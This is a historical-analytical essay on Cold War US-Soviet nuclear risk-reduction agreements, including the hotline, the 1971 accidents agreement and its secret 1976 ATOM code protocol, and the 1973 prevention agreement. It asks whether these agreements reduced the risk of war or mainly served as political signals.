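# Did Cold War nuclear risk-reduction agreements reduce risk, or mainly send political signals?

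## The agreements and how one could tell whether they worked

Nuclear-armed states use risk-reduction agreements to try to lower the chance of a war that neither side wants. They agree to keep a communications link open, to tell each other about accidents and missile launches, to consult in a crisis, or to follow rules of conduct when their ships and aircraft meet. Unlike most arms-control treaties, these agreements do not limit the number of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline, a direct text link between Washington and Moscow, in 1963, and signed further agreements between 1971 and 1989.

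These agreements address inadvertent escalation, in which accident, error or misreading pushes states toward war without anyone deciding to start one. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US government described this danger in a working paper that led to the hotline. Steven Miller recounts its reasoning in a 2020 analysis for the Stanley Center: a government can see provocation where its rival intended none, or mistake an accident or unauthorized act for a deliberate one, and such errors are more dangerous in a crisis. The best-known case is a false alarm, in which a warning system reports an attack that is not happening.

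Nobody has fought a nuclear war since the two governments signed these agreements, but analysts disagree about how much credit the agreements deserve. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) argue that the message centers set up under a 1987 agreement have effectively minimized the risk of miscalculation and misunderstanding. Rose Gottemoeller is a former US arms-control negotiator, so she knows the centers well but is not neutral, and the two concede that there is little public evidence of causation. In *Great Power Risk Reduction Measures and Lessons for the Asia-Pacific*, the Russian researcher Dmitry Stefanovich (2022) considers the agreements on military incidents a valuable tool, but calls the 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war "boilerplate" that largely repeats existing international law.

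### The agreements, 1963–1989

| Date | Agreement | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline | A direct text link between Washington and Moscow for use in emergencies |
| 30 September 1971 | 1971 accidents agreement | Immediate notice of certain nuclear accidents and warning-system detections; advance notice of some missile launches |
| 25 May 1972 | Incidents-at-sea agreement | Rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other, with a yearly review by the two navies |
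| 22 June 1973 | 1973 prevention agreement | A pledge of restraint, and of urgent consultation when nuclear war threatens |
| 30 September 1976 | 1976 protocol | Six short coded messages for emergencies under the 1971 accidents agreement |
| 15 September 1987 | Risk reduction centers | A message center in each capital, with staff on duty around the clock |
| 31 May 1988 | 1988 launch agreement | At least 24 hours' notice of every strategic ballistic missile launch |
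| 1989 | Dangerous-activities agreement | Rules for forces near each other in peacetime, covering accidental border crossings and interference with command networks |
| 23 September 1989 | Strategic exercises agreement | At least 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year |

Most of these commitments outlived the Soviet Union. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the hotline memorandum, the agreements of 1971, 1972 and 1973, the risk reduction centers and both 1989 agreements as still in force in January 2020. It does not list the 1976 protocol, which was apparently secret until the Carter Presidential Library released a copy in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

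Several later agreements filled gaps in earlier ones. The 1971 accidents agreement covered only launches that would leave national territory in the direction of the other party. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* explains that the agreements before 1988 dealt with some strategic launches but not all. The 1988 launch agreement closed that gap, and it requires the two sides to send the notices through the centers they had created a year before.

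### Signaling and risk reduction

Skeptics suspect that governments signed such agreements mainly as political signals to publics, allies or third countries, regardless of whether the agreements would help in an emergency. The 1973 *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* is open to this suspicion. In its first article, the United States and the Soviet Union agree that removing the danger of nuclear war is "an objective of their policies", and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreement in Washington during a summit visit.

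But an agreement can both send a political signal and reduce risk. Why a government signed is a separate question from what happened afterward. A president may want a ceremony and also leave behind a working teletype circuit, and sincere negotiators may produce a text that nobody ever uses. A signal can itself lower risk if it makes the other side a little less ready to assume the worst. Stefanovich makes roughly this case for a 2000 statement in which five nuclear powers declared that none of their weapons were aimed at any state. Outsiders can hardly verify this, and crews could probably re-aim the missiles within minutes, but he welcomes the statement for what it conveys about the governments' intentions.

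Whether an agreement was made public is a rough test of motive. Governments that keep an agreement secret cannot be seeking applause for it, so the secrecy of the 1976 protocol is evidence that it was not a show for voters or allies. But a public agreement is not necessarily a show, since the hotline was public from the start and has carried real traffic.

Some critics feared that the agreements would do harm by "lulling" governments or the public, making them less watchful or less willing to pay for defense. If lulling occurs, an agreement could provide a useful message channel and still leave its signatories worse off, so any verdict has to allow for the possibility that an agreement did harm as well as that it had no effect.

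### How a message could prevent a war

Most of the agreements rely on notification, in which one government promises to tell another about a defined event before or after it happens. For such a message to prevent a war after an accident or false alarm, six things have to go right.

1. Someone notices the event.
2. Someone with authority decides to report it.
3. The message goes out.
4. It reaches the people who are weighing a response.
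5. Those people believe it.
6. They act differently because of it.

The benefit disappears if any one of these steps fails. If, for illustration, each step succeeded nine times in ten and failures were independent, the whole chain would succeed only 53% of the time. Real failures would probably not be independent. The suspicion that makes an official slow to report a fault to a rival also makes the rival slow to believe the report, so the chain is likely to be weakest in a crisis, when it matters most.

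Reporting is awkward because a government must admit to an adversary that its own weapons or radars have gone wrong. The 1971 accidents agreement also leaves room for judgment about when to report. In the text accompanying the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, the duty to report a warning-system detection applies only if the occurrence "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". An officer who has already recognized a false alarm may reasonably conclude that no such risk exists.

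Even a true and reassuring message has no effect if it arrives after the decision, and sending one takes time. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), officials estimated that the Pentagon could transmit a message of two or three sentences over the hotline within five minutes of the president approving it. Translating an incoming Soviet message had typically taken about ten minutes more. Warning of a missile from a nearby submarine leaves less time than that. The National Security Archive recounts that Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide who took a call about one such false report in October 1979, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

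A notification can fail to reach the right people within the receiving government. In 1995 Norwegian scientists gave the Russian Foreign Ministry advance notice of a research rocket launch. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that the notice never reached the Defense Ministry, so the early-warning crews did not know what they were looking at.

Reassuring messages are hard to trust because a government planning a surprise attack would also have reason to send them. A secure channel can confirm that a message came from Moscow or Washington, but not that it is true. Recipients have to judge that from their own sensors, the other side's past record and what else its forces are doing.

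The last step is the hardest for outsiders to observe. If officers have already dismissed an alarm after checking their own radars, a message from the other capital may comfort them but changes no decision. A message prevents a war only if they would otherwise have done something dangerous. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who defend the centers, accept that whether these lower risk "depends on who reads the messages and how they react".

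Some of the agreements are meant to work before an emergency begins. Countries give notice of a planned launch or exercise before it can cause alarm, so nobody has to detect an accident or admit to one under pressure, although the notice still has to reach the radar crews. The incidents-at-sea agreement works even earlier, because it requires captains to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks, which prevents collisions if they obey. Those rules can succeed without a single emergency message, so a count of messages would miss their effect.

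### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence that an agreement worked is its use in an emergency. According to the State Department's account, reproduced in *Hot Line Agreement*, the hotline prevented possible misunderstanding of US fleet movements in the Mediterranean during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Such an episode shows that officials chose to send a message and that it arrived, but rarely what the recipient would have done without it. The account also comes from one of the governments that built the hotline. Pentagon officials who described the hotline in 1977 noted that former presidents had chosen not to release information about their uses of it, apart from the 1967 exchanges. A lack of known messages is therefore weak evidence that leaders sent none.

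If an accident or a false alarm fell within an agreement's terms and the responsible government sent nothing, that can count heavily against the agreement, because the process failed at the decision to report. US warning systems produced several false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) documents the resulting alert measures in US strategic forces and the Soviet diplomatic reactions. But a silence counts as a failure only if the duty to report applied. Officials may have judged that there was no risk of war, resolved the matter before a message could help, or used another channel. The case against an agreement is strongest where the other side could see the event, might well have misread it, and heard nothing.

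The United States and Russia exchanged over 25,000 notifications under New START, a 2010 treaty limiting strategic weapons, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov say that such numbers do not in themselves show a reduction in risk. The routine traffic does show that the equipment works, that the staff know the formats and that a message has a known path through the receiving bureaucracy. Operators also test the line every two hours. All this makes it more likely that an emergency message would be sent and delivered successfully, but it is little evidence of whether leaders would report an embarrassing accident or believe a rival who reported one. Russia Matters notes that the centers have no intended role in managing crises and do not replace the hotline.

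Historians can check public claims about motive against private records of the negotiations. After the 1987 agreement, several American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had narrowed the centers' role to limit the influence of Congress, where Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted a more ambitious design. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov found in declassified CIA reports on the talks that the US delegation had proposed various roles, including notices of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation had insisted on limiting the centers to nuclear matters. Private records have their own bias, since officials also write to justify themselves to colleagues. At best, they show what people wanted, not whether the agreement prevented an accidental war.

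### Why the absence of war settles little

The absence of nuclear war after the agreements is weak evidence that they reduced risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agreement halves the chance that a false alarm leads to war, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. That would be a large achievement, but it would raise the probability that ten false alarms all end harmlessly only from 99.0% (0.999¹⁰) to 99.5% (0.9995¹⁰).

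The peace was almost equally likely under both views, so it is barely evidence for either. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the agreement worked would raise that to about 50.1%. On the same assumptions, it would take about 4,600 harmless alarms to bring the odds that the agreement worked to ten to one.

The result depends on the numbers. If each false alarm carried a 1 in 10 chance of war and the agreement cut this to 1 in 20, the probability of ten alarms all passing without war would be 35% without the agreement and 60% with it. Ten harmless alarms would then be at least modest evidence that the agreement worked. But few people who doubt the agreements believe that false alarms were ever that dangerous. Even strong statistical evidence of lower risk would not show that the agreement caused it, because better computers, more cautious officers or the fear of retaliation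 could have lowered the risk over the same years. The larger question of whether nuclear weapons themselves "kept the peace" between the superpowers also remains open. Leitenberg (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*, documents far more frequent threats and deliberations about nuclear use than many scholars and officials had acknowledged, but still declines to answer it.

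We can learn more from how close each episode came to war. Martin Hellman compares the record to sixty-six tosses of a coin, all of which landed on the side that means no war. The coin is probably safe if every toss fell flat at once, but less so if some teetered on edge first. The 1962 toss clearly teetered, since President Kennedy later put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. Judging the agreements this way means asking who kept each near miss from escalating, what they knew at the time, and whether a message from the other side played a part.

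The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study Congress called for in its defense authorization act for 2020, concluded that past cases are so rare that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) similarly finds that only a handful of crises since 1945 have made nuclear use even remotely plausible, far too few for forecasters to test their skill.

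The National Academies committee found that near misses and false alerts can provide some statistical information, but that analysts must fill the gaps with models, war games and expert judgment. Experts disagree even about whether some factors, such as missile defenses, raise or lower the danger. Adversaries, unlike earthquakes, also change their behavior in response to the risks they perceive, which makes the analysis harder. The committee did not try to calculate the risk of nuclear war, and warned that any single overall figure "may have little or no policy relevance". It could not tell whether the overall risk was rising or falling.

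It also sorted the ways a nuclear war might begin into seven overlapping classes: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic (where a third party draws the nuclear powers in), accidental, unauthorized and misinformed. Notices about accidents and launches mainly address the last three. They might also calm a leader who is considering a first strike because an attack seems imminent. They do little to restrain a leader who wants a war or who deliberately raises the danger to extract a concession. An agreement could therefore work as intended while the total risk of nuclear war rose for other reasons.

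The National Academies committee was more hopeful about narrower questions. It concluded that comparing the risk under two options may be more useful to a decision maker than an absolute figure. For these agreements, that means comparing what officials did in a particular accident, alarm or crisis with what they would probably have done without the agreement. The comparison still involves judgment, but archives and participants' recollections can inform it, whereas no one has comparable evidence for the yearly probability of nuclear war.

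## The 1971 accidents agreement and its secret coded messages

The 1971 accidents agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which American and Soviet delegations opened in November 1969 to limit long-range missiles and the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems that might shoot them down. According to the U.S. Department of State, both delegations showed concern about accidental war in early side discussions, and two special working groups followed. One dealt with exchanging information after a nuclear incident, the other with improving the hotline. The groups had resolved the main issues by the summer of 1971, and on 30 September the two governments signed an agreement on each subject in Washington. They did not agree on limits for the weapons themselves until May 1972.

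On this account, the agreement looks like a joint technical project. Declassified records of the talks show that the Soviets also wanted something more political, a common US-Soviet position on attacks by other countries.

### Moscow's proposal on "provocative" attacks

In Vienna on 30 April 1970, the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, set out his government's interests. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, summarized the statement in a telegram, which the State Department later printed in a footnote to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970). Semenov wanted the two sides to take measures, some joint and some separate, against accidental and unauthorized launches, and to agree on what to do if one happened. He also wanted to reduce the chance of war "through provocative attack by a third party". His only concrete example was a geographic limit on missile submarine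 patrols.

The safety problem was real because a warning system can track a missile that rises from the ocean without showing whose submarine fired it. A third country might therefore strike one superpower and leave it to blame the other, a route to war that the National Academies committee called catalytic. The remedy, limits on patrols, also had military value for Moscow because it would presumably have kept American submarines farther from Soviet targets.

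Semenov then went further in a note he handed to Smith at a concert. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 9 July 1970. According to Kissinger's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Dobrynin that the note seemed "almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that had committed provocative acts. Dobrynin did not dispute this reading. He said the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording, that he had worried people would read too much into it, and that Moscow would drop the clause if the Americans objected. But he added that an agreement on provocative attack was "the major political fact" for the Soviet Union, whatever the individual clauses said.

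Moscow proposed some kind of joint action, though apparently as an opening bid that Soviet diplomats would give up easily. The evidence comes from the American side, and Kissinger had reasons to make the proposal sound dramatic. But a later American instruction supports his account. It barred the delegation from discussing whether the two countries should cooperate against an attack, which would hardly have been necessary if nobody had raised the idea.

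### Was the proposal aimed at China?

No Soviet official names China in these records. Semenov spoke of a third party, which could also have meant Britain or France, since both had nuclear weapons. But China was the only nuclear power that had recently exchanged fire with the Soviet Union, in border clashes in 1969.

American officials had China in mind. The State Department's *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East* (2006) includes a paper that Kissinger sent to Nixon in December 1969 and described as speculative. It argued that Soviet negotiators had tried to impress Peking with the prospect of a US-Soviet rapprochement at China's expense. It also suggested that Moscow might see the arms talks as "a kind of reinsurance" against an American reaction if Soviet forces took punitive measures against China. But it warned against seeing a grand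 design in Soviet diplomacy, much of which was probably improvised.

Nixon himself linked the Soviet position on arms control to China in June 1970. Kissinger had reported that the Soviet idea of a limited arms deal was to restrict ABM systems to defense against attacks by third countries. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna*, Nixon underlined that sentence and wrote "very significant! China" beside it. His comment was about missile defenses, not accidents, so it is only indirect evidence about Semenov's note.

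China was probably the main target of the Soviet proposal, but the evidence is circumstantial and comes more from what Americans believed than from what Soviet officials are known to have said.

### Why Washington refused

Washington did not immediately refuse the Soviet proposal. In the July conversation, Kissinger said that the technical means of notification were under study and that he expected no great difficulty with them. He treated the cooperative arrangements that Moscow had in mind separately, because they would mean "a significant change in the international environment" since the Second World War. He said that Nixon considered the subject too political for SALT and wanted to handle it at a higher level. Kissinger was using the proposal to press for broader talks on fundamental issues, and Dobrynin avoided answering him.

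By the autumn the American position was firmer, and officials were willing to talk with Moscow about third-country attacks but not to promise joint action. The Verification Panel, an interagency committee that Kissinger chaired, prepared US positions for the talks. The State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* from one session that autumn records that the delegation could discuss the "purely informational aspects" of reassuring each other about accidental launches or unidentified objects, but not whether the two countries should cooperate against an attack that had happened or was about to. The panel did ask the US arms control agency for a formula for diplomatic exchanges if either side believed a provocative attack was imminent, an idea close to the consultation pledge in the later 1973 prevention agreement.

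The State Department published these decisions without the discussion behind them, so explaining the ban requires some inference. The most likely reason is that Nixon was trying to improve relations with China. In December 1969, as American and Chinese diplomats prepared to resume talks in Warsaw, he ordered that officials should "under no circumstances" tell Dobrynin about the talks. The State Department volume shows that the previous administration had routinely given Dobrynin detailed records of such talks. Even a vague US-Soviet alliance against provocative countries would have looked to Peking like the collusion it feared. It might also have encouraged Moscow to think that Washington would tolerate a strike on China. By the time the two governments signed the accidents agreement, Nixon had announced that he would visit China.

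Another dispute was about bargaining. Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles and ABM systems together, while Moscow would have accepted a narrower deal. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, on 19 October 1970 the panel asked its working group whether the governments could conclude an accidents agreement separately, and whether Soviet interest in one might help Washington get the larger agreement. Someone wrote "No!!" in the margin beside the first question. The later session nevertheless left open the possibility of a separate agreement, and the governments signed one eight months before they limited any weapons. By signing, the Americans gave up any leverage they might have had from Soviet interest in accidents.

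The final text stays within the limits the panel had set. It covers accidents and unidentified objects, commits neither government to joint action, and does not mention third parties or provocative attacks. Its preamble states that reducing the risk of nuclear war is "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country", a phrase that would have suited anyone trying to reassure Peking.

### What the two governments promised

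The agreement has nine short articles. In Article 1, each government agrees to maintain and improve its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons, "as it deems necessary". A government that considered its existing safeguards good enough could do nothing more and still comply.

Article 2 requires each side to immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The side that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it before it does damage. No other article requires physical action during an emergency.

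Article 3 requires the two sides to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with the systems or their communications. This requirement again applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war.

Article 4 requires each government, without any such condition, to give advance notice of any planned missile launch that will go beyond its national territory in the direction of the other side. It sets no minimum notice period and no requirements for the notice's contents. In 1987 the governments moved these notices to the risk reduction centers under *Protocol I to the Agreement*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists.

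Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side undertakes to reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret its actions. It "may" also send or request information when it thinks the danger of war warrants this. Because the message is optional, a government that stays silent in such a case breaks no duty to notify.

Article 6 makes the hotline the primary channel for urgent information and lets governments send other information through any channel, including ordinary diplomatic ones. The remaining articles provide for consultations "as mutually agreed", set no expiry date, and bring the agreement into force on signature.

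### Who decides whether there is a risk of war

How much the agreement requires depends mostly on the condition in Articles 2 and 3, but the text does not say who judges whether an event meets it. In practice, the government that has the information has to decide, and that same government would be embarrassed to report the event.

Read strictly, the condition requires immediate notice of any event that "could" create a risk. Officers who cannot yet tell whether the objects on their screens are missiles cannot rule out a risk, so their government should send a notice before it has finished checking. On a looser reading, which probably comes more naturally to officers on duty, they check first and have nothing to report if the alarm proves false. The wording allows both readings, which lead to opposite behavior in the most common kind of false alarm.

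The agreement also has no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. This matters less for some articles than for others, because the other side can sometimes see for itself whether they are being followed.

- American satellites and radars could observe many Soviet missile launches and Soviet systems could observe American ones, so a government that broke Article 4 risked discovery.
- A nuclear explosion would be hard to hide. An accident that came close to one, inside a closed military base, might never become known.
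- A false detection exists only in the computers and logs of the government that made it. Unless someone leaks the story or forces visibly go on alert, the other side cannot know that there was anything to report.

So the agreement is weakest on false alarms, where a government can stay silent at least risk of discovery.

Leaving out enforcement arguably made sense. Verifying compliance with Article 3 would have required each side to show the other how its warning system worked and where it failed, which would have helped an attacker. Penalties might also have discouraged the admissions that the agreement was supposed to produce. Aviation regulators face a similar problem and often promise leniency to pilots who report their own mistakes, but they can also investigate a crash and compare the reports with what they find. Washington and Moscow had no arrangement for investigating each other's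 warning systems.

### Six messages, from ATOM 111 to ATOM 666

American and Soviet representatives signed a supplementary protocol to the 1971 agreement in Geneva on 30 September 1976, five years to the day after the original signing. They worked through the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that handled questions about the SALT agreements. The protocol took effect on 30 March 1977. The U.S. Department of Defense attached a copy, marked secret, to the paper on crisis communications that it prepared for the White House that year.

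The protocol's stated purpose was to send emergency notices over the hotline faster. Each side kept the full text of a set of agreed messages. To send one, it would transmit only the code word ATOM, which marked the message as an immediate notification under the 1971 accidents agreement, and a three-digit number that identified the situation.

| Short message | Situation | What the full message tells the receiver | What the receiver must send back |
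|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation | The incident has occurred, and details follow | Information it considers necessary |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | The sender urgently requests clarification and will provide more information | Appropriate information it has, urgently |
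| ATOM 333 | Someone or something has interfered with warning systems or their communications | The sender urgently requests clarification and will provide more information | Appropriate information it has, urgently |
| ATOM 444 | After a failed launch, a missile without a nuclear weapon has left or may leave national territory in a direction that could cause alarm | The sender wants to prevent misinterpretation, and details follow | Information it considers necessary |
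| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the sender might misinterpret the receiver's actions | The sender urgently requests clarification and will provide more information | Appropriate information it has, urgently |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the receiver might misinterpret the sender's actions | The sender is giving notice of the incident, and details follow | Information it considers necessary |

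Three of the messages are announcements (111, 444 and 666) and three are questions (222, 333 and 555). After any of the six, the receiver must immediately take "all actions within its power" that fit the aims of the 1971 accidents agreement. After a question, it must also urgently send any appropriate information it has, whereas after an announcement it can decide whether it has anything worth adding.

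ATOM 444 fills a gap in the 1971 text. Article 4 requires advance notice only of planned launches toward the other side. A test missile meant to land inside the Soviet Union required no notice, but if it veered off course, American radar operators might mistake it for an attack. The message applies only when the missile carries no nuclear weapon, so a government that had accidentally launched a nuclear-armed missile would presumably have to use ATOM 111.

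ATOM 555 and ATOM 666 turn the vague Article 5 into two usable messages. If a nuclear explosion occurred at sea and neither government knew the cause, Washington could send ATOM 555 to ask whether Moscow was involved, or ATOM 666 to explain that its forces were reacting to the explosion and not preparing an attack. The sender of either message need not know who was responsible, so both could be used after an attack by a third country. This is probably the closest the two governments came to addressing Semenov's provocative attack in the accidents agreement or its supplement, and they did not promise to act together against an attacker.

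The protocol still left the decision to notify to each government's discretion. The first three messages repeat the condition about a risk of war. For the other three, the sender must deem the notification or request warranted. A government may also skip the codes if it considers another form of notification more appropriate.

### How ATOM 222 would work

Suppose one night in 1978 American sensors detect several unidentified objects. Officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon call a conference to assess the threat. Someone has to raise the possibility of notifying Moscow, and someone has to judge that the detection could create a risk of war.

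The president then had to approve the message. The 1977 Pentagon paper describes this rule for all outgoing hotline traffic, although approval could come through the secretary of state, the secretary of defense or the national security adviser. Before releasing any message, coded or not, the duty officer at the command center had to call the White House Situation Room to confirm that the text was authentic and that the president had approved it.

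The operator then sends the words "ATOM 222" over one of the hotline's teletype circuits, which reached Moscow either by undersea cable through Europe or by satellite. The protocol saves time because Washington doesn't have to draft a message or wait for Moscow to translate it, since the Soviet side already has the agreed text in Russian. American officials did not know how a message traveled from the Moscow terminal to Leonid Brezhnev, but experience suggested that it reached him very quickly.

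Soviet officials now know that American warning systems have detected something and that American officials consider it dangerous. They do not know how many objects there are or where they are heading, because the standard message has no place for these details. The Americans have promised to send more information as soon as possible. Meanwhile, Soviet officials must search their own records and reply with whatever appropriate information they have.

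The protocol has no code for the reply. It would come as ordinary Russian text, which the Pentagon would have to translate before the White House could use it. The protocol therefore speeds up the question more than the reply, even though American officials need the reply.

The value of the reply depends on what the objects are. If they come from a Soviet rocket test, Moscow can give the time, place and direction of the launch, and American officers can check these details against their own tracking data rather than trust Moscow. If the objects are a false reading caused by a faulty computer chip, Moscow can say only that it has launched nothing. That would be true, but a government that had launched an attack would say the same. And if the attack is real, asking about the objects reveals to Moscow that the United States has detected the missiles.

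ATOM 222 is thus most useful when the objects are real and harmless, but it could also help when they do not exist. During an alarm, American bomber crews might start their engines and missile crews might go on alert, and Soviet intelligence could notice without knowing why. A message from Washington about unidentified objects would give Soviet leaders an innocent explanation and might stop them from responding with an alert of their own. It would not matter that Moscow could offer only a denial, because Moscow would be the side that needed reassurance.

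### Does the secrecy show that the agreement was serious?

Public events and private records both support reading the 1971 signing as a political signal. The arms talks had gone on for almost two years without limiting a single weapon, and the accidents and hotline agreements gave both governments a result to show. They signed in public, in Washington, and twelve days later Nixon announced that he would visit Moscow in the spring. When Kissinger and Dobrynin discussed the accidents agreement privately in July 1970, they spent most of their time on its political meaning and its place in the wider bargain. Kissinger treated notification, which would be the agreement's main subject, as a technical matter that officials could settle easily.

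The agreement could still have been useful. Notification may have been easy to settle because both governments really wanted to avoid an accidental war. But if the 1971 text were the only evidence, a skeptic could call the agreement a gesture with so many loopholes that it committed neither government to anything.

The 1976 protocol is hard to explain as a political signal, because a secret agreement could not win votes, calm allies or worry Peking. The secrecy is not certain, since the National Security Archive says only that the protocol "may have been entirely secret" until 2013. But the protocol's contents also suggest a practical purpose, which was to avoid delays from drafting and translating messages in an emergency.

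The secrecy may have had ordinary causes. The commission's rules made its proceedings confidential, and officials may have preferred not to publish code words that a hoaxer could imitate. Détente had also become a liability for President Ford, who faced an election that November and might not have wanted attention for another deal with Moscow. None of these motives supports the idea that the protocol was a show for the public.

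The list of code words might have been a signal between the two governments that they could still cooperate while détente was fading. Or the standing commission may have needed something to agree on at its regular meetings, and found a list of code words easier to negotiate than most other subjects. Both explanations are possible, but they could apply to almost any technical agreement, and neither explains the care taken to distinguish an incident that one side might misread from one that the other side might misread.

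The more serious objection is that careful drafting does not show that governments would have sent the messages. Arms-control officials had months to write the six messages, but the people who would have to use them were duty officers, a national security adviser who had just been woken, and a president who might be hearing of the protocol for the first time. The U.S. Department of Defense described regular tests of the hotline terminals in 1977, and said that operators in the two capitals worked together hourly and had a good professional rapport. It did not describe any rehearsal in which senior officials had to decide whether to send an ATOM message. The drafters had also left every government free to conclude that an event did not qualify.

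This objection is largely right. The protocol is good evidence that some officials in both governments wanted the 1971 accidents agreement to work in an emergency, so it is hard to argue that the agreement was only for show. But it doesn't do much to show what a president or general secretary would do. Shorter messages help only after someone has decided to tell a rival that something may have gone wrong. American leaders faced that decision when their warning systems produced a series of false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

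## The 1973 prevention agreement and the crisis that October

In 1973, three years before they agreed on their secret code words, the two governments publicly signed the more ambitious prevention agreement. It consists of pledges of restraint and consultation, with no provisions for message formats or equipment. Of all the agreements, it fits the skeptics' view best. The records of its negotiation are mostly about China, NATO and domestic opinion, and neither leader relied on it much in the crisis four months later.

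### From a renunciation to an objective

In May 1972 Soviet officials proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger soon told Chinese officials about the proposal. In a record held by the University of North Texas, he explains that Washington could not consider an agreement that "implies the right to use nuclear weapons against other countries". A renunciation without conditions would also have damaged NATO, which relied on American nuclear weapons to deter an attack by larger Soviet conventional forces.

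In July Moscow offered a second draft, meant to protect both sides' allies. American officials asked what it would still allow, and Soviet leaders answered on 7 September in a note published by the Office of the Historian as *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*. They wrote that either superpower could use nuclear weapons to defend its European allies against a conventional attack by the other, but that both should "localize" the nuclear fighting and avoid anything that might make their own countries targets. They rejected further exceptions for helping countries without a formal alliance, as in the Middle East, and for stopping a move that upset the global balance, such as sending troops into India. Those exceptions, they argued, would make the treaty "almost pointless".

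The first answer would have alarmed West European governments, since it allowed for a nuclear war in Europe that spared Soviet and American cities.

By then Kissinger had brought in the British. In a record published by the National Security Archive (2021), the British diplomat Sir Thomas Brimelow describes a day of White House talks on 10 August 1972. Kissinger disliked two drafts his own staff had written, so Brimelow and an American aide, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, prepared a third that afternoon. The British had pressed for wording that affirmed American loyalty to the UN Charter and to existing treaties. Kissinger saw at once that the only thing in the new draft that would attract Moscow was its deference to the status of the two superpowers.

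Kissinger told Brimelow that no American official outside the White House knew of the Soviet proposals. The secrecy lasted beyond Kissinger's trip to the Soviet Union in May 1973, after which the log of the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 916, Conversation 14* still listed upcoming briefings for Secretary of State William Rogers and his deputy.

During that trip, Kissinger negotiated for four days at Zavidovo, a Soviet hunting lodge outside Moscow. On 15 May he gave Chinese diplomats an annotated copy of the resulting text, along with the last Soviet draft. The language changed considerably between that draft and the signed *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*.

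| Subject | Last Soviet draft before Zavidovo | Text signed on 22 June 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of nuclear war | The two sides "solemnly agree to remove" it | Removing it is "an objective of their policies" |
| Wars to be excluded | Nuclear war between the two signatories | Also nuclear war between either signatory and any other country |
| Threat or use of force | Each side "will refrain" where peace may be endangered | Each agrees "to proceed from the premise" that it will refrain |
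| Quarrels among other countries | Consultation if they risk any nuclear conflict | Consultation only if they risk a nuclear war involving a signatory |
| Commitments left untouched | Treaties and agreements | Treaties, agreements and "other appropriate documents" |

Most of these changes weakened the promise or protected third countries. For example, the reference to other documents let Washington claim that its letters and communiqués to friendly governments still applied, including those to China, which was not an ally.

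The signed agreement no longer contained the renunciation of nuclear weapons. At his press briefing on the day of the signing, Kissinger (1973, *News Conference by Henry Kissinger*) said the agreement was about preventing war and placed no particular restraint on how anyone fought if prevention failed. One journalist suggested that the two governments had agreed on "the desirability of motherhood". Another asked why the Senate would not vote on the text as a treaty. Kissinger answered that it was a general statement of policy and required no particular positive action from the United States.

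### The duty to consult

Article IV comes closest to an operational promise. If there appears to be a risk of nuclear conflict, the two governments must "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert it. The risk may arise between the two governments, between one of them and another country, or from a dispute among other countries that could draw either of them into a nuclear war.

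The 1973 agreement does not say who must perceive a risk of nuclear war before the two sides have to consult. Unlike the 1971 accidents agreement, it specifies no channel for communication, and it does not say what a government must disclose. It also does not require either side to hold back its forces during consultations. A president could send a message while raising the alert level of his bombers and still comply.

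Article V lets each side inform its allies and the United Nations about the consultations but does not require it to. Article VI preserves the right of self-defense and existing alliance commitments, and a government that wanted to use force could often cite either.

Kissinger did not expect the duty to consult to change much. According to the commentary he gave the Chinese, Washington and Moscow would "no doubt" consult "in any event" if nuclear war threatened. He was trying to reassure Beijing that the agreement did not create a new partnership, so he had reason to play down the duty. But the remark was probably true, since the two governments had consulted over the hotline in 1967 without any agreement requiring it.

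### What Moscow wanted

Soviet leaders valued the agreement as recognition of their equality with the United States. Kleiman (1973), a *New York Times* journalist, reported in *Preventing Nuclear War* that Soviet commentators ranked it first among about twenty US-Soviet agreements concluded since May 1972. Brezhnev suggested that the two countries were taking on a "special responsibility" for peace. The United States had already accepted equality in nuclear weapons, and it now seemed to have accepted equality in managing crises.

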